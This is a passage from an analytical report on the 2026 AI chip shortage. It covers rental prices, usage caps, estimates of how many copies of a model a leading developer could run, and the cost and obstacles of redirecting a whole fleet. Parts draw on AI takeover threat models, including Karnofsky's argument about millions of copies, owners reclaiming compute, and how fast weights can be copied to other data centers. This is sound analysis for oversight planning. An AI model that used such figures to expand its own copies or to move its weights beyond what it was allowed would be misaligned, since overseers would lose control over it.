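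Much of the new demand came from coding agents. Weekly token use on OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March. Alderson's *What next for the compute crunch* cites figures from GitHub's chief operating officer on commits, or saved changes to code, whose number grew over three months at a rate that would multiply it 14-fold in a year. Alderson treats this as a crude measure of demand for inference, since people make commits too.

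In May 2026 Epoch AI compared growth in token demand with growth in supply. The number of tokens Google processed had been growing about tenfold a year, as had the estimated total for all providers. The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing only about 3.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI is much less certain about the levels of supply and demand than about which is growing faster. It estimated that the world's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion output tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. The estimate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and 500 million with 128,000. To estimate demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, which gave between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a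 second.

If supply and demand kept growing at those rates, the time until demand caught up would be:

years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

For requests with 25,000 tokens of input, demand would take less than five months to exceed the Blackwell chips' capacity at the top of the demand range, and just over three years at the bottom. At 128,000 tokens, all but the lowest demand estimates would already exceed that capacity. Epoch AI's figures thus support its conclusion that a shortage was likely for agents with long inputs, but they can't show when a general shortage would begin.

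Part of this growth in tokens needs no extra chips, because inference keeps getting cheaper. Patel says the cost of inference at a given quality falls about 60-fold a year. GPU rents are better evidence of a shortage than token growth, because they show what people will pay for the chips themselves. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

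The table lists the available rental prices. They come from several sources that track different kinds of deals, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Date | Chip | Rent per chip-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | H100 | About $8 |
| October 2024 | H100 | Under $2 on resale markets |
| October 2025 | H100 | About $1.70 |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 |
| Early September 2026 | B200 | $5.52–6.38 |
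| Late November 2026 | H200 | $6.53 |
| Early December 2026 | B200 | $6.62–8.92 |

The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Renting an H200 in November cost nearly three times as much as renting an H100 in March, and the better memory alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

### Usage limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic introduced weekly limits on Claude subscriptions in August 2025. According to SuperDataScience, the company said a small fraction of users were running Claude around the clock and using up capacity that others needed. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Someone on the $200-a-month plan could expect 240 to 480 hours a week of Sonnet 4, its mid-sized model, and 24 to 40 hours of the larger Opus 4.

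The Sonnet limit allowed the equivalent of 1.4 to 2.9 sessions running continuously through a 168-hour week, so it affected only people who ran several sessions at once. The Opus limit allowed at most a quarter of one continuous session.

By spring 2026 this wasn't enough. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic told subscribers they would reach their session limits faster at peak hours. The company also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A flat monthly price set with human users in mind doesn't cover an agent program that sends requests all day. A few weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had said that a default setting for how the model thinks had been lowered. Users were suspicious, and some asked why they were getting less from a paid product.

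Scarce capacity can also restrict use through outages, even without a formal limit. In March, Alderson's *Is the AI Compute Crunch Here?* noted that Anthropic's status page showed 98.92% uptime for claude.ai over 30 days, which means nearly eight hours of disruption. Alderson attributes the outages to excess demand, although software faults can also cause them.

Anthropic loosened its usage limits in May 2026, after renting SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* reports that the company promised to double Claude Code's five-hour limits within a month and to end peak-hour restrictions for Pro and Max subscribers. It also gave API customers much higher limits for its Opus models. The speed of the change is good evidence that Anthropic had set the limits because it lacked chips.

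OpenAI saved capacity partly by dropping products. It began closing Sora, its video generator, as Codex reached four million weekly developers. GitHub at one point stopped accepting new subscribers to its Copilot coding assistant, as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT Plus in 2023.

### The market cools

The first clear signs that the shortage was easing came in late November. SemiAnalysis told clients on November 24 that SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12, as Parekh reports. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, so SpaceX had in effect dropped the premium it charged smaller customers.

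Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market rate. Anthropic's reasons aren't public, but newer chips may have been better value. An H200 counts as one H100e and a GB200 as 2.53, so SpaceX's new Blackwell rents come to between $4 and $4.75 per H100e-hour, compared with about $5 for the H200s.

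Some AI developers also found that they had rented too much computing capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, which draws on conversations with brokers. McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, describes a well-known start-up that was subletting capacity even though it earned tens of millions of dollars a month. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply in the weeks before it was published.

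Part of the overhang came from a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centers abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that about 300 megawatts of capacity needs new tenants as a result (凤凰网, *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？*, 2026). The head of one neocloud put the figure at perhaps 1 gigawatt, but didn't think that was enough to cause a severe glut (Сизов, *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, 2026). Worldwide sales figures support that view, since a gigawatt of GB200s is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100e, or roughly two weeks of sales at the third quarter's pace.

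Measures of the fall differ. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. Ornn, an index company that tracks completed deals, found B300 rents 24% below their mid-October level and B200 rents about 9% below their early November level. Yet rents had lost only a small part of the year's increase. B200 rents in early December were still 40% higher than three months before by Ornn's figures, and 20% higher by SemiAnalysis's.

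Whether rents keep falling depends on the supply of chips and the demand for tokens. The bank JPMorgan forecast in June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. On the demand side, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November, so its customers would have to buy nearly twice as many tokens for its revenue to stay the same. McKay cites data from OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp suggesting that overall spending on AI had stalled because use wasn't growing fast enough to make up for lower prices. If that continues, providers will have less money to spend on chips. But the data cover only some customers, and rents rose sharply over much of the same period, so it is too early to say that demand has weakened.

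The shortage hasn't ended for everyone. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported in November that companies which rent chips and resell them as a service were finding it harder to get enough capacity. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says rents are falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast connections, and still rising steeply for large, well-connected ones. SpaceX rents out large clusters, so Musk has an interest in saying this. SpaceX is also trying to rent chips, but only GB300s that are already running. It would use them to run its Grok models, which would free all the Colossus 2 capacity it hasn't rented out for training.

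### Who gains and who loses

High prices favor whoever earns the most from each chip. In 2026 that was Anthropic, which could pay for expensive short-notice capacity out of its fast-growing revenue. Owners of chips that weren't already rented out also gained. Universities and small companies lost, along with anyone whose use of AI was worthwhile at $2 an hour but not at $6. Rationing by price is also the only one of these methods that encourages existing renters to give up chips they don't need, because they can profit by subletting them.

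Long contracts favor buyers with good credit. Anthropic, OpenAI and the hyperscalers could borrow more easily than others, and for most of 2026 they reserved nearly all new chips for as long as five years. SemiAnalysis says the market for leases shorter than three years almost stopped. New AI laboratories could rarely commit to five years, so they competed for the few chips left over. Buyers who sign long contracts risk overpaying if rents fall. A start-up that signed for 1,000 H100s at $4 an hour each in 2023 owed $35 million a year, and by late 2024 a competitor could rent the same number for half as much.

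A seller can let some buyers skip ahead in the queue, and large buyers can trade places. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Musk had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s reserved for Tesla to X, the social media company, instead. X therefore got chips sooner, and Tesla had to wait longer. A company without such connections that waited 8 to 11 months for chips could end up starting to train a model after its competitors had released theirs.

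Usage caps limit heavy users so that light users keep their access. They spread capacity over many customers while keeping the subscription price stable, so developers use them when they don't want to drive people away. Of the four methods, caps do the most to stop a single customer from running many copies, although a customer with several accounts or an API contract can get more capacity. The developer doesn't have to apply the same caps to its own staff or agents.

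### Can a newcomer get a large block quickly?

Newcomers have needed powerful backers to get chips when supply is tight. Inflection AI was a year old when it announced its 22,000-chip cluster in June 2023, in the middle of the shortage. It was building the cluster with CoreWeave and had just raised $1.3 billion from investors that included Microsoft and Nvidia, the chips' maker, which few other start-ups could have asked for help. According to SuperDataScience, teams that hadn't reserved H100s from the three largest clouds still couldn't reliably get them on demand in early 2026.

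AI chips were easier to get in 2024, when xAI, now SpaceX's AI unit, built Colossus. xAI says it installed 100,000 H100s in 122 days. The company was about a year old, but it had $6 billion in new funding, and its founder's other companies were already among Nvidia's large customers.

The fastest known transfer of a large block was Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1 during the shortage of 2026. The Decoder reported in May that more than 220,000 GPUs at the site would come online within a month. Those GPUs provided about 1% of the AI computing power then in operation. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), the whole deal covered about 325,000 GPUs, including chips in Colossus 2. The price works out at about $5.30 per GPU-hour. SpaceX soon made a similar agreement with Google for about 110,000 GPUs.

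Anthropic didn't have to wait for TSMC or Nvidia, because SpaceX already had the chips running and wasn't making full use of them. A newcomer with enough money could in principle have made the same deal, but few sellers had so many chips to spare, and SpaceX had good reason to prefer tenants that could pay $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

Buyers get more for their money in the looser market of December 2026, but they still can't get a large block of chips immediately. SemiAnalysis says a buyer can now book 20,000 GB300s, but only for use starting in February 2027. Nvidia is working with several neoclouds to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for leases of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts with short leases in mind.

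A block of 20,000 GB300s provides about 50,000 H100e, the same capacity as the H200s that Anthropic is giving up. Renting it at SpaceX's new Blackwell rates would cost $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion a year. The block is about 0.16% of the roughly 31 million H100e installed worldwide by the end of September, so a newcomer would need about six such blocks to reach 1%.

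## How many copies could a leading developer run?

OpenAI had about 11% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Published estimates of how many copies of a model a developer of that size could run range from a few hundred thousand to several hundred million. They are based on different chips, models and definitions of a copy. In some estimates, a copy is a running session that produces text at a certain speed, while in others it is the amount of work one person does in an eight-hour day, which a fast session might finish in an hour.

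### From chips to workers

Estimates that start from computing power mostly use some version of this formula:

workers = (chips × peak operations per second × 86,400 × utilization) ÷ (operations per token × tokens per worker-day)

The first bracket gives the number of operations a fleet performs in a day (86,400 seconds). Utilization here means the share of peak arithmetic speed that the chips achieve. Dividing this daily total by the operations needed for each token gives tokens per day, and dividing that by the tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work gives the number of workers.

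Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated that the company had 1.1 million H100e, with a 90% range of 800,000 to 1.4 million, and used 44% of them, or 480,000, for inference. At their peak 8-bit speed, 480,000 H100e could perform 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI assumed they would perform about 10²⁵, or 12% of that. (Its own utilization figure was lower because it used the faster 4-bit speed for chips that support it.) GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token. Given that range and the uncertainty in utilization, Epoch AI concluded that the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

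It also estimated OpenAI's traffic directly, from the number of ChatGPT messages and a guess at API use, and got 20 trillion tokens a day. Its final estimate combines the two and has a median of 19 trillion.

The first method estimates how many tokens the chips could produce, and the second estimates how many people requested. The middle of the first range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 32 trillion, so OpenAI may have been able to produce two-thirds more tokens than it did. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many tokens match one worker's output.

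### How many tokens is a day's work?

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a worker's day. The simpler one uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch put at about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that comes to 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thinking.

The other uses software tasks from METR, an organization that measures which tasks AI models can complete and how long those tasks take people. GPT-5 usually uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

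| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per worker-day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. With 7 million workers, each would use 2.7 million tokens a day, close to the middle of the range for software tasks. The median therefore depends mostly on those tasks, and the thinking-speed method mainly raises the top of the 90% range.

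A blogger reached a similar number of tokens per worker. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) prices an AI worker at $691 a month on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which charges $12 per million output tokens. That buys about 58 million tokens a month, or 2.7 million per working day. The $90 billion a year that AI providers were earning in March 2026 would have paid for 10.9 million such workers worldwide. After combining this estimate with those from two other methods, 01.me settled on 6.8 million.

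OpenAI's part of that revenue, about $25 billion, would have paid for 3 million workers, less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for five months earlier. The revenue-based count excludes any use that OpenAI gives away and assumes that every dollar bought output tokens at Google's list price. Both methods are rough, and a difference of a factor of two or three is fairly close agreement for this subject.

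Seven million workers would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the AI copies could not replace 7 million people, because the estimate covers only tasks that the models can do. Even the best models still fall short on many tasks. In November 2026 Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*.

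### Using the whole fleet

The 7 million workers would run only on the chips that serve customers. Redirection means taking chips from their present work and using them to run copies for one purpose. Epoch AI didn't estimate what OpenAI could do by redirecting everything, but its figures are easy to scale up. Inference took 44% of the fleet in October 2025, so the whole fleet could run:

7 million ÷ 0.44 ≈ 16 million workers

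By the end of the year Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet was larger, at 1.74 million H100e:

7 million × (1.74 million ÷ 480,000) ≈ 25 million workers

The last row of the table assumes that OpenAI's fleet grew three- to fourfold during 2026, which is roughly consistent with its spending and Patel's figures.

| Chips running copies | H100e | Tokens per day | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference chips, October 2025 | 480,000 | 19 trillion | 7 million |
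| Whole fleet, October 2025 | 1.1 million | 43 trillion | 16 million |
| Whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 69 trillion | 25 million |
| Whole fleet, end of 2026 | 5.2–7.0 million | 207–276 trillion | 76–102 million |

Only the first row is Epoch AI's own result. The other rows assume that OpenAI still runs GPT-5, that research chips run it as well as serving chips do, and that nothing prevents OpenAI from moving all of them at once. Epoch AI's 90% range also grows in proportion, so for the fleet at the end of 2025 it runs from 1.5 million to 1.1 billion workers.

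Agents that work around the clock would also avoid the nightly dip in customer demand. A redirected fleet running at its peak rate all day would produce 22% more tokens than it would average under DeepSeek's daily demand cycle, and 45% more than under the public marketplace's cycle. Li found that newer chips run more agents per H100e, so the last row may be too low.

The worker count measures output, not the number of sessions running at once. The end-of-2025 fleet's 69 trillion tokens a day is about 800 million a second. If each session produced 50 tokens a second, the fleet would be running 16 million sessions at once.

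### The chips that trained the model

Older estimates started from the chips used for training. A developer that can train a very capable model must have a lot of chips, and after training it can use the same chips to run the model.

Holden Karnofsky used this argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). The essay imagines that a developer trains the first human-level AI system in about 2036, using 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy then needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run:

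10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky notes that this would be equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and that the copies could earn money to rent more chips.

No developer has a fleet of that size today. Performing 10³⁰ operations in a year would take 16 million H100e running constantly at their peak 8-bit speed, or 53 million at 30% utilization. The world had about 31 million H100e installed by the end of September 2026. If each copy used the same 10¹⁴ operations per second, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have run 3.4 million copies at 10% utilization.

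The estimate of how much computing power each copy needs is mostly guesswork in this method. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second is a tenth of the central estimate in a report by Ajeya Cotra that based its forecasts on comparisons with biology. Epoch AI mentions 10¹⁵ for the human brain. If a digital worker needed that much, OpenAI's inference chips in October 2025 could have run only about 100,000 of them, roughly a seventieth of the number Epoch AI got by counting tokens.

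Lukas Finnveden avoided guessing the running cost in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023). Suppose a model has p parameters, developers train it on m tokens per parameter, and running it takes k operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running does, because the software also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If training lasts N seconds:

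operations to train = 3 × k × p × (m × p)

operations to produce one token = k × p

tokens per second on the training chips = 3 × m × p ÷ N

The compute needed to run the model, k, cancels out. Since m × p is the total number of training tokens, the chips can produce tokens three times as fast as they processed them in training. For example, chips that trained a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days could produce about 10 million tokens a second, enough for 200,000 sessions at 50 tokens a second. The formula assumes that the chips achieve the same utilization in training and inference. If they reached 30% of their peak in training but only 10% in inference, they could run a third as many sessions as the formula gives.

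Finnveden also estimated a lower bound for the world. In 2023 a quarter of the world's AI chips could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. Training on that quarter for a year would have produced a model with 11 trillion parameters. The same chips could then have run the model at 23 million tokens a second, or about 500,000 sessions at 50 tokens a second. Bigger training runs lead to more copies, though not proportionally. A hundred times as much computing would train a model with ten times as many parameters, and the training chips could then produce ten times as many tokens a second.

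Other estimates are similar or larger. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing 10 words a second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a powerful future model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected size of clusters by about 2027.

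The number of chips used to train a model is now a poor guide to how many copies its developer could run. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was probably at least 17 times as large as the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, so it could run at least 17 times as many copies as that cluster could. A later reviewer of Finnveden's post still thought its main point was important, but advised readers to discount the exact numbers because they depend on developers continuing to train models in the same way.

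### Fewer copies or slower ones

*AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superhuman AI, required an estimate of how many copies of an AI researcher a leading company could run. Dean (2025) estimated in the summary of *Compute Forecast* that by the end of 2027 the company could run about a million copies at 50 times the speed of human thought, using only 6% of its chips. The detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.

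The two versions imply different total outputs. The summary equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, which is about 670 tokens. A million copies would therefore produce about 670 million tokens a second, but the copies in the table would produce 260 million. The lower figure comes to about 22 trillion tokens a day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's inference in October 2025.

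Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and actual sales had reached about 20 million by then. The forecast for the end of 2026 was 40 million, which sales probably passed before that date. The rest of the forecast is more speculative because it assumes that AI researchers greatly improve the efficiency of their own models during 2027. Over that year, the smartest model in the scenario shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion.

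If the company used all its chips to run copies, the table's 600,000 copies would become 10 million and the summary's 1 million would become 17 million. Dean didn't expect this to happen. More AI researchers would need more chips for their experiments, and a company that used every chip to run the researchers would have none left for experiments.

Dean also shows that the same chips can run very different numbers of copies. The example uses 1,000 imaginary inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and a model whose 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes.

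To run as many copies as possible, the company puts the whole model on every chip. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, which leaves 11 terabytes for the copies' stored context, enough for 440 copies. For every step, the chip reads 5 terabytes of parameters and 11 terabytes of context:

720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens per second for each copy

The 1,000 chips would run 440,000 copies at this speed. The company could make the copies faster by spreading each instance of the model over 10 chips and giving it only 10 requests at a time, but it could then run only 1,000 copies. Ten chips can read 7,200 terabytes a second, and each step would read 5.3 terabytes, so each copy would produce about 1,350 tokens a second.

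| Use of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As many copies as possible | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Fast copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

Making each copy 30 times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440 and the total output by 93%. A developer would accept this only for work it can't divide among many copies, such as a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

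The context in this example takes 1.25 megabytes per token. Kimi K2.6, a real model with a tenth as many parameters, needs about 30 kilobytes. Many more copies of a model with similarly compact context could fit into the same memory, but arithmetic speed would then limit them.

### Counting memory instead of arithmetic

The most recent estimate, in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole world. Li and Bye started from the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. They converted the memory into a number of chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, then multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can run at once. They counted each nonstop session of a top model, such as those that power Claude Code and Codex, as one agent.

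Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once. Each could work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee, so together they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents if they used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

No developer will have all of that hardware, so the next table scales the estimate to three possible shares: OpenAI's share at the end of 2025; 14%, half of the 28% that Patel's figures imply for OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026; and 25%, half of a combined 50%.

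| Developer's share of the chips | Frontier-model agents | DeepSeek V4 Pro agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | 3.6–19 million | 210 million |
| 14% | 4.6–24 million | 270 million |
| 25% | 8–43 million | 480 million |

A developer would have to use its entire fleet, including its research chips, to reach these numbers. If it needed half of its chips for research, it could run half as many agents. Li and Bye also warn that delays in building data centers could keep some of the chips out of use after manufacturers ship them, so the developer might have to wait before it could run this many.

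This estimate gives far fewer agents per chip than the GPT-5 estimate. If the current sales trend continues, chip designers will have sold roughly 120 million H100e by the end of 2027, so 33–171 million agents would amount to 0.3 to 1.4 per H100e. The GPT-5 estimate implies about nine sessions per H100e at 50 tokens a second, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro estimate about 16. At Li and Bye's ratio for frontier models, OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet could have run 0.5 to 2.5 million agents at once, rather than 16 million.

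The lower figure is probably closer to the truth for the best models doing long tasks. Li and Bye's estimate uses serving benchmarks and models from 2026, and it counts each agent as a continuously running session. Epoch AI's 2025 figures come largely from ChatGPT, where most conversations are short. Even so, 0.5 to 2.5 million agents running around the clock would work as many hours as 2 to 10 million full-time employees.

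### The estimates compared

The estimates answer different questions, so the last column of this table is not a range for any single quantity.

| Estimate | Fleet | Model | Meaning of "copy" | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Training chips, about 2036 | Imagined human-level system | System running for a year | About 300 million |
| Finnveden, 2023 | A quarter of the world's chips | Largest they could train in a year | Session at 50 tokens a second | 500,000 |
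| Dean, April 2025 | 6% of the leader's chips, late 2027 | Imagined superintelligent system | Session at 430 tokens a second, or at 50 times human speed | 600,000, or 1 million |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | GPT-5 | One person's eight-hour day | 7 million |
| The same, scaled up | OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | GPT-5 | One person's eight-hour day | 25 million |
| 01.me, March 2026 | Worldwide paid use | Several | One employee's monthly work | 6.8 million |
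| Li and Bye, October 2026 | World supply of memory, 2025–2027 | Frontier models | Continuously running session | 33–171 million |
| The same, scaled down | 11% of that supply | Frontier models | Continuously running session | 3.6–19 million |

These estimates are easier to compare in tokens per second. Finnveden's half a million sessions would produce 23 million tokens a second, OpenAI's inference chips in 2025 about 220 million, and Dean's 600,000 copies about 260 million. Dean's count of copies is far lower than Epoch AI's count of workers mainly because each copy is so fast.

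### Which inputs matter most

The size of OpenAI's chip fleet is one of the smaller uncertainties. The number of copies it could run depends much more on the model and the work each copy does.

| Input | Range | Change in the number of copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of each request's input | 8,000 to 128,000 tokens | 40-fold |
| Tokens per worker-day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |
| Model, on the same chips | Frontier model or DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11- to 58-fold |
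| Operations per GPT-5 token | 100 to 600 billion | 6-fold |
| Utilization of peak arithmetic | 5% to 30% | 6-fold |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e | 1.8-fold |

These effects overlap, so multiplying them all together would exaggerate the uncertainty. Long inputs, for instance, are one reason that utilization is low.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, running Kimi K2.6 at 50 tokens a second per session, could run 400 million sessions with 8,000 tokens of input but only 10 million with 128,000. Agents tend to have inputs near the longer end of this range. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agent work with long inputs and many steps now makes up most inference traffic, and that its benchmark, which supports inputs of a million tokens, reuses more than 95% of stored context. Reusing context reduces the arithmetic needed, but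 the context still takes up memory, so an estimate based only on arithmetic can be far too high for the number of agents the chips could run.

The number of tokens per task is partly the developer's choice. Models often do better if they think for longer or make several attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if a developer makes a system more capable by using more computing power on each task, it can run proportionally fewer copies. If GPT-5 had needed ten times as many tokens to match a human worker, OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet could have run 2.5 million AI workers instead of 25 million.

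Difficult tasks also use more tokens than easy ones. A comment on Finnveden's post gives figures for a system that was then among the best on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The system used 2.6 million tokens on the median fix, about as much as Epoch AI's median worker uses in a day, and more than 11.8 million on the most demanding tenth of fixes.

Efficiency gains, by contrast, increase the number of copies a fleet can run. In research published by Epoch AI in September 2026, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the computing power needed had fallen as fast, the fleet that could run 25 million workers at the end of 2025 could run 325 million of the same ability a year later, with no new chips. The gain from efficiency is probably smaller, though, because some of the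 fall in cost may come from lower profit margins or cheaper hardware.

Developers have used part of this gain to build models that need more computing power to run. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate put the price of GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens, while Anthropic charges $50 for the same amount of output from Fable 5.1. The number of copies a fleet can run therefore rises much faster for last year's model than for the best current one.

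Direct measurements could soon replace several of these inputs. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now replays real coding sessions on different chips and measures how many agents each system can serve without becoming too slow for customers. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* says the main result is the number of agents per megawatt of power, and that Nvidia's Blackwell systems lead the first tests. The calculation for a developer would then be short:

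copies = megawatts × agents per megawatt

Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts. Running 16 million sessions at once on that capacity would require serving about 8,200 agents per megawatt. Li and Bye's ratio for frontier models implies only about 250 to 1,300.

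## What would have to be displaced to redirect a fleet?

Suppose a company like OpenAI or Anthropic decided to use most of its chips for one purpose for a month. Such a company uses about half of its chips for research and the other half to serve customers. Redirecting all the research chips and half of the serving chips would free about 75% of the fleet. Turning customers away would cost the company money, while pausing research would mostly delay that work, because training software saves its progress regularly and can resume an interrupted run later.

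### The price of a month

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. The immediate loss from redirecting half of its serving chips would be:

lost revenue = monthly revenue × share of paid requests turned away

If half the chips handled half the requests, Anthropic would lose $2.8 billion. The loss might be smaller, because serving fleets have spare capacity outside the busiest hours. Average use was 82% of the peak at DeepSeek and 69% on the public inference marketplace. Half the chips, running at full capacity all day, could therefore handle at most 61% to 72% of the usual requests. That would reduce the loss to $1.6 billion to $2.2 billion, but only if many customers agreed to wait until night.

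Anthropic would have to pay for the chips in any case. Its computing bill was $9.9 billion for the quarter, or $3.3 billion a month. If half of that went on serving customers, half of the serving chips would cost about $0.8 billion a month. Turning customers away would therefore cost two to three and a half times as much as renting the same amount of computing power at Anthropic's average price. A developer would turn customers away only if it couldn't rent enough chips in time or wanted to hide that it was looking for them.

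Half a month's revenue is about $1.7 billion for OpenAI, which takes in nearly $40 billion a year. Anthropic's figure was about the same in May, when Fortune (2026) reported that the company was on track for more than $40 billion a year. Redirecting a fleet becomes more expensive as revenue grows.

The loss could also outlast the month, because customers can easily switch providers and those who left might not come back. If Anthropic permanently lost a tenth of its sales, that would cost it another $6.7 billion over the following year, more than twice the largest estimate for the month.

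A developer can limit the damage by choosing whom to turn away. In August 2025, shortly after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI was short of chips, and Sam Altman published its priorities, which The Stack reproduced. Paying ChatGPT users came first, followed by existing API customers up to the capacity OpenAI had promised them, then improvements for free users, and finally new API business. OpenAI had room for only about 30% more API traffic. If a redirection followed these priorities, new API customers and free users would lose service first, with little immediate loss of revenue. Taking half of the serving chips might still mean breaking promises to businesses that had reserved capacity.

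### What the owners of the chips could refuse

Epoch AI points out that cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. When a developer rents chips directly, the owner receives the same rent whatever the developer runs on them, so the owner has little financial reason to object to how they are used.

A developer may not control the chips that serve its models through a cloud company's own service, and redirecting them would cost the cloud company income. Amazon, Google and Microsoft received $360 million in 2025 as their share of Claude sales. OpenAI probably has even less control over the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue.

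An owner can easily refuse to supply more chips. In January 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company allocates new GPUs first to its own Copilot products, then to research and development, and then to customers of its Azure cloud. But she said that some of Microsoft's largest customers had bought the use of their GPUs for the chips' entire useful life. If Microsoft dislikes what one of those customers is doing with the GPUs, it can take them back only if the contract allows it.

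SpaceX kept more power over the chips it rents to Anthropic. Its filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, includes the original 90-day notice clause. Elon Musk also publicly reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026), Willison calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

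The two companies have since changed the terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that there are now two agreements, and that neither side can give notice before January 2027 on one and March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX couldn't use the notice clause to recover any of the chips before April 2027. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, almost as much as its entire monthly computing bill in the third quarter. An owner that thought its tenant was doing something dangerous could still cut the power the same day and settle the contract dispute later.

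### Moving the model

Copying a model to other chips takes very little time. The parameters of Kimi K2.6 fill 500 gigabytes, so sending them to another data center over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take:

500 × 8 ÷ 100 = 40 seconds

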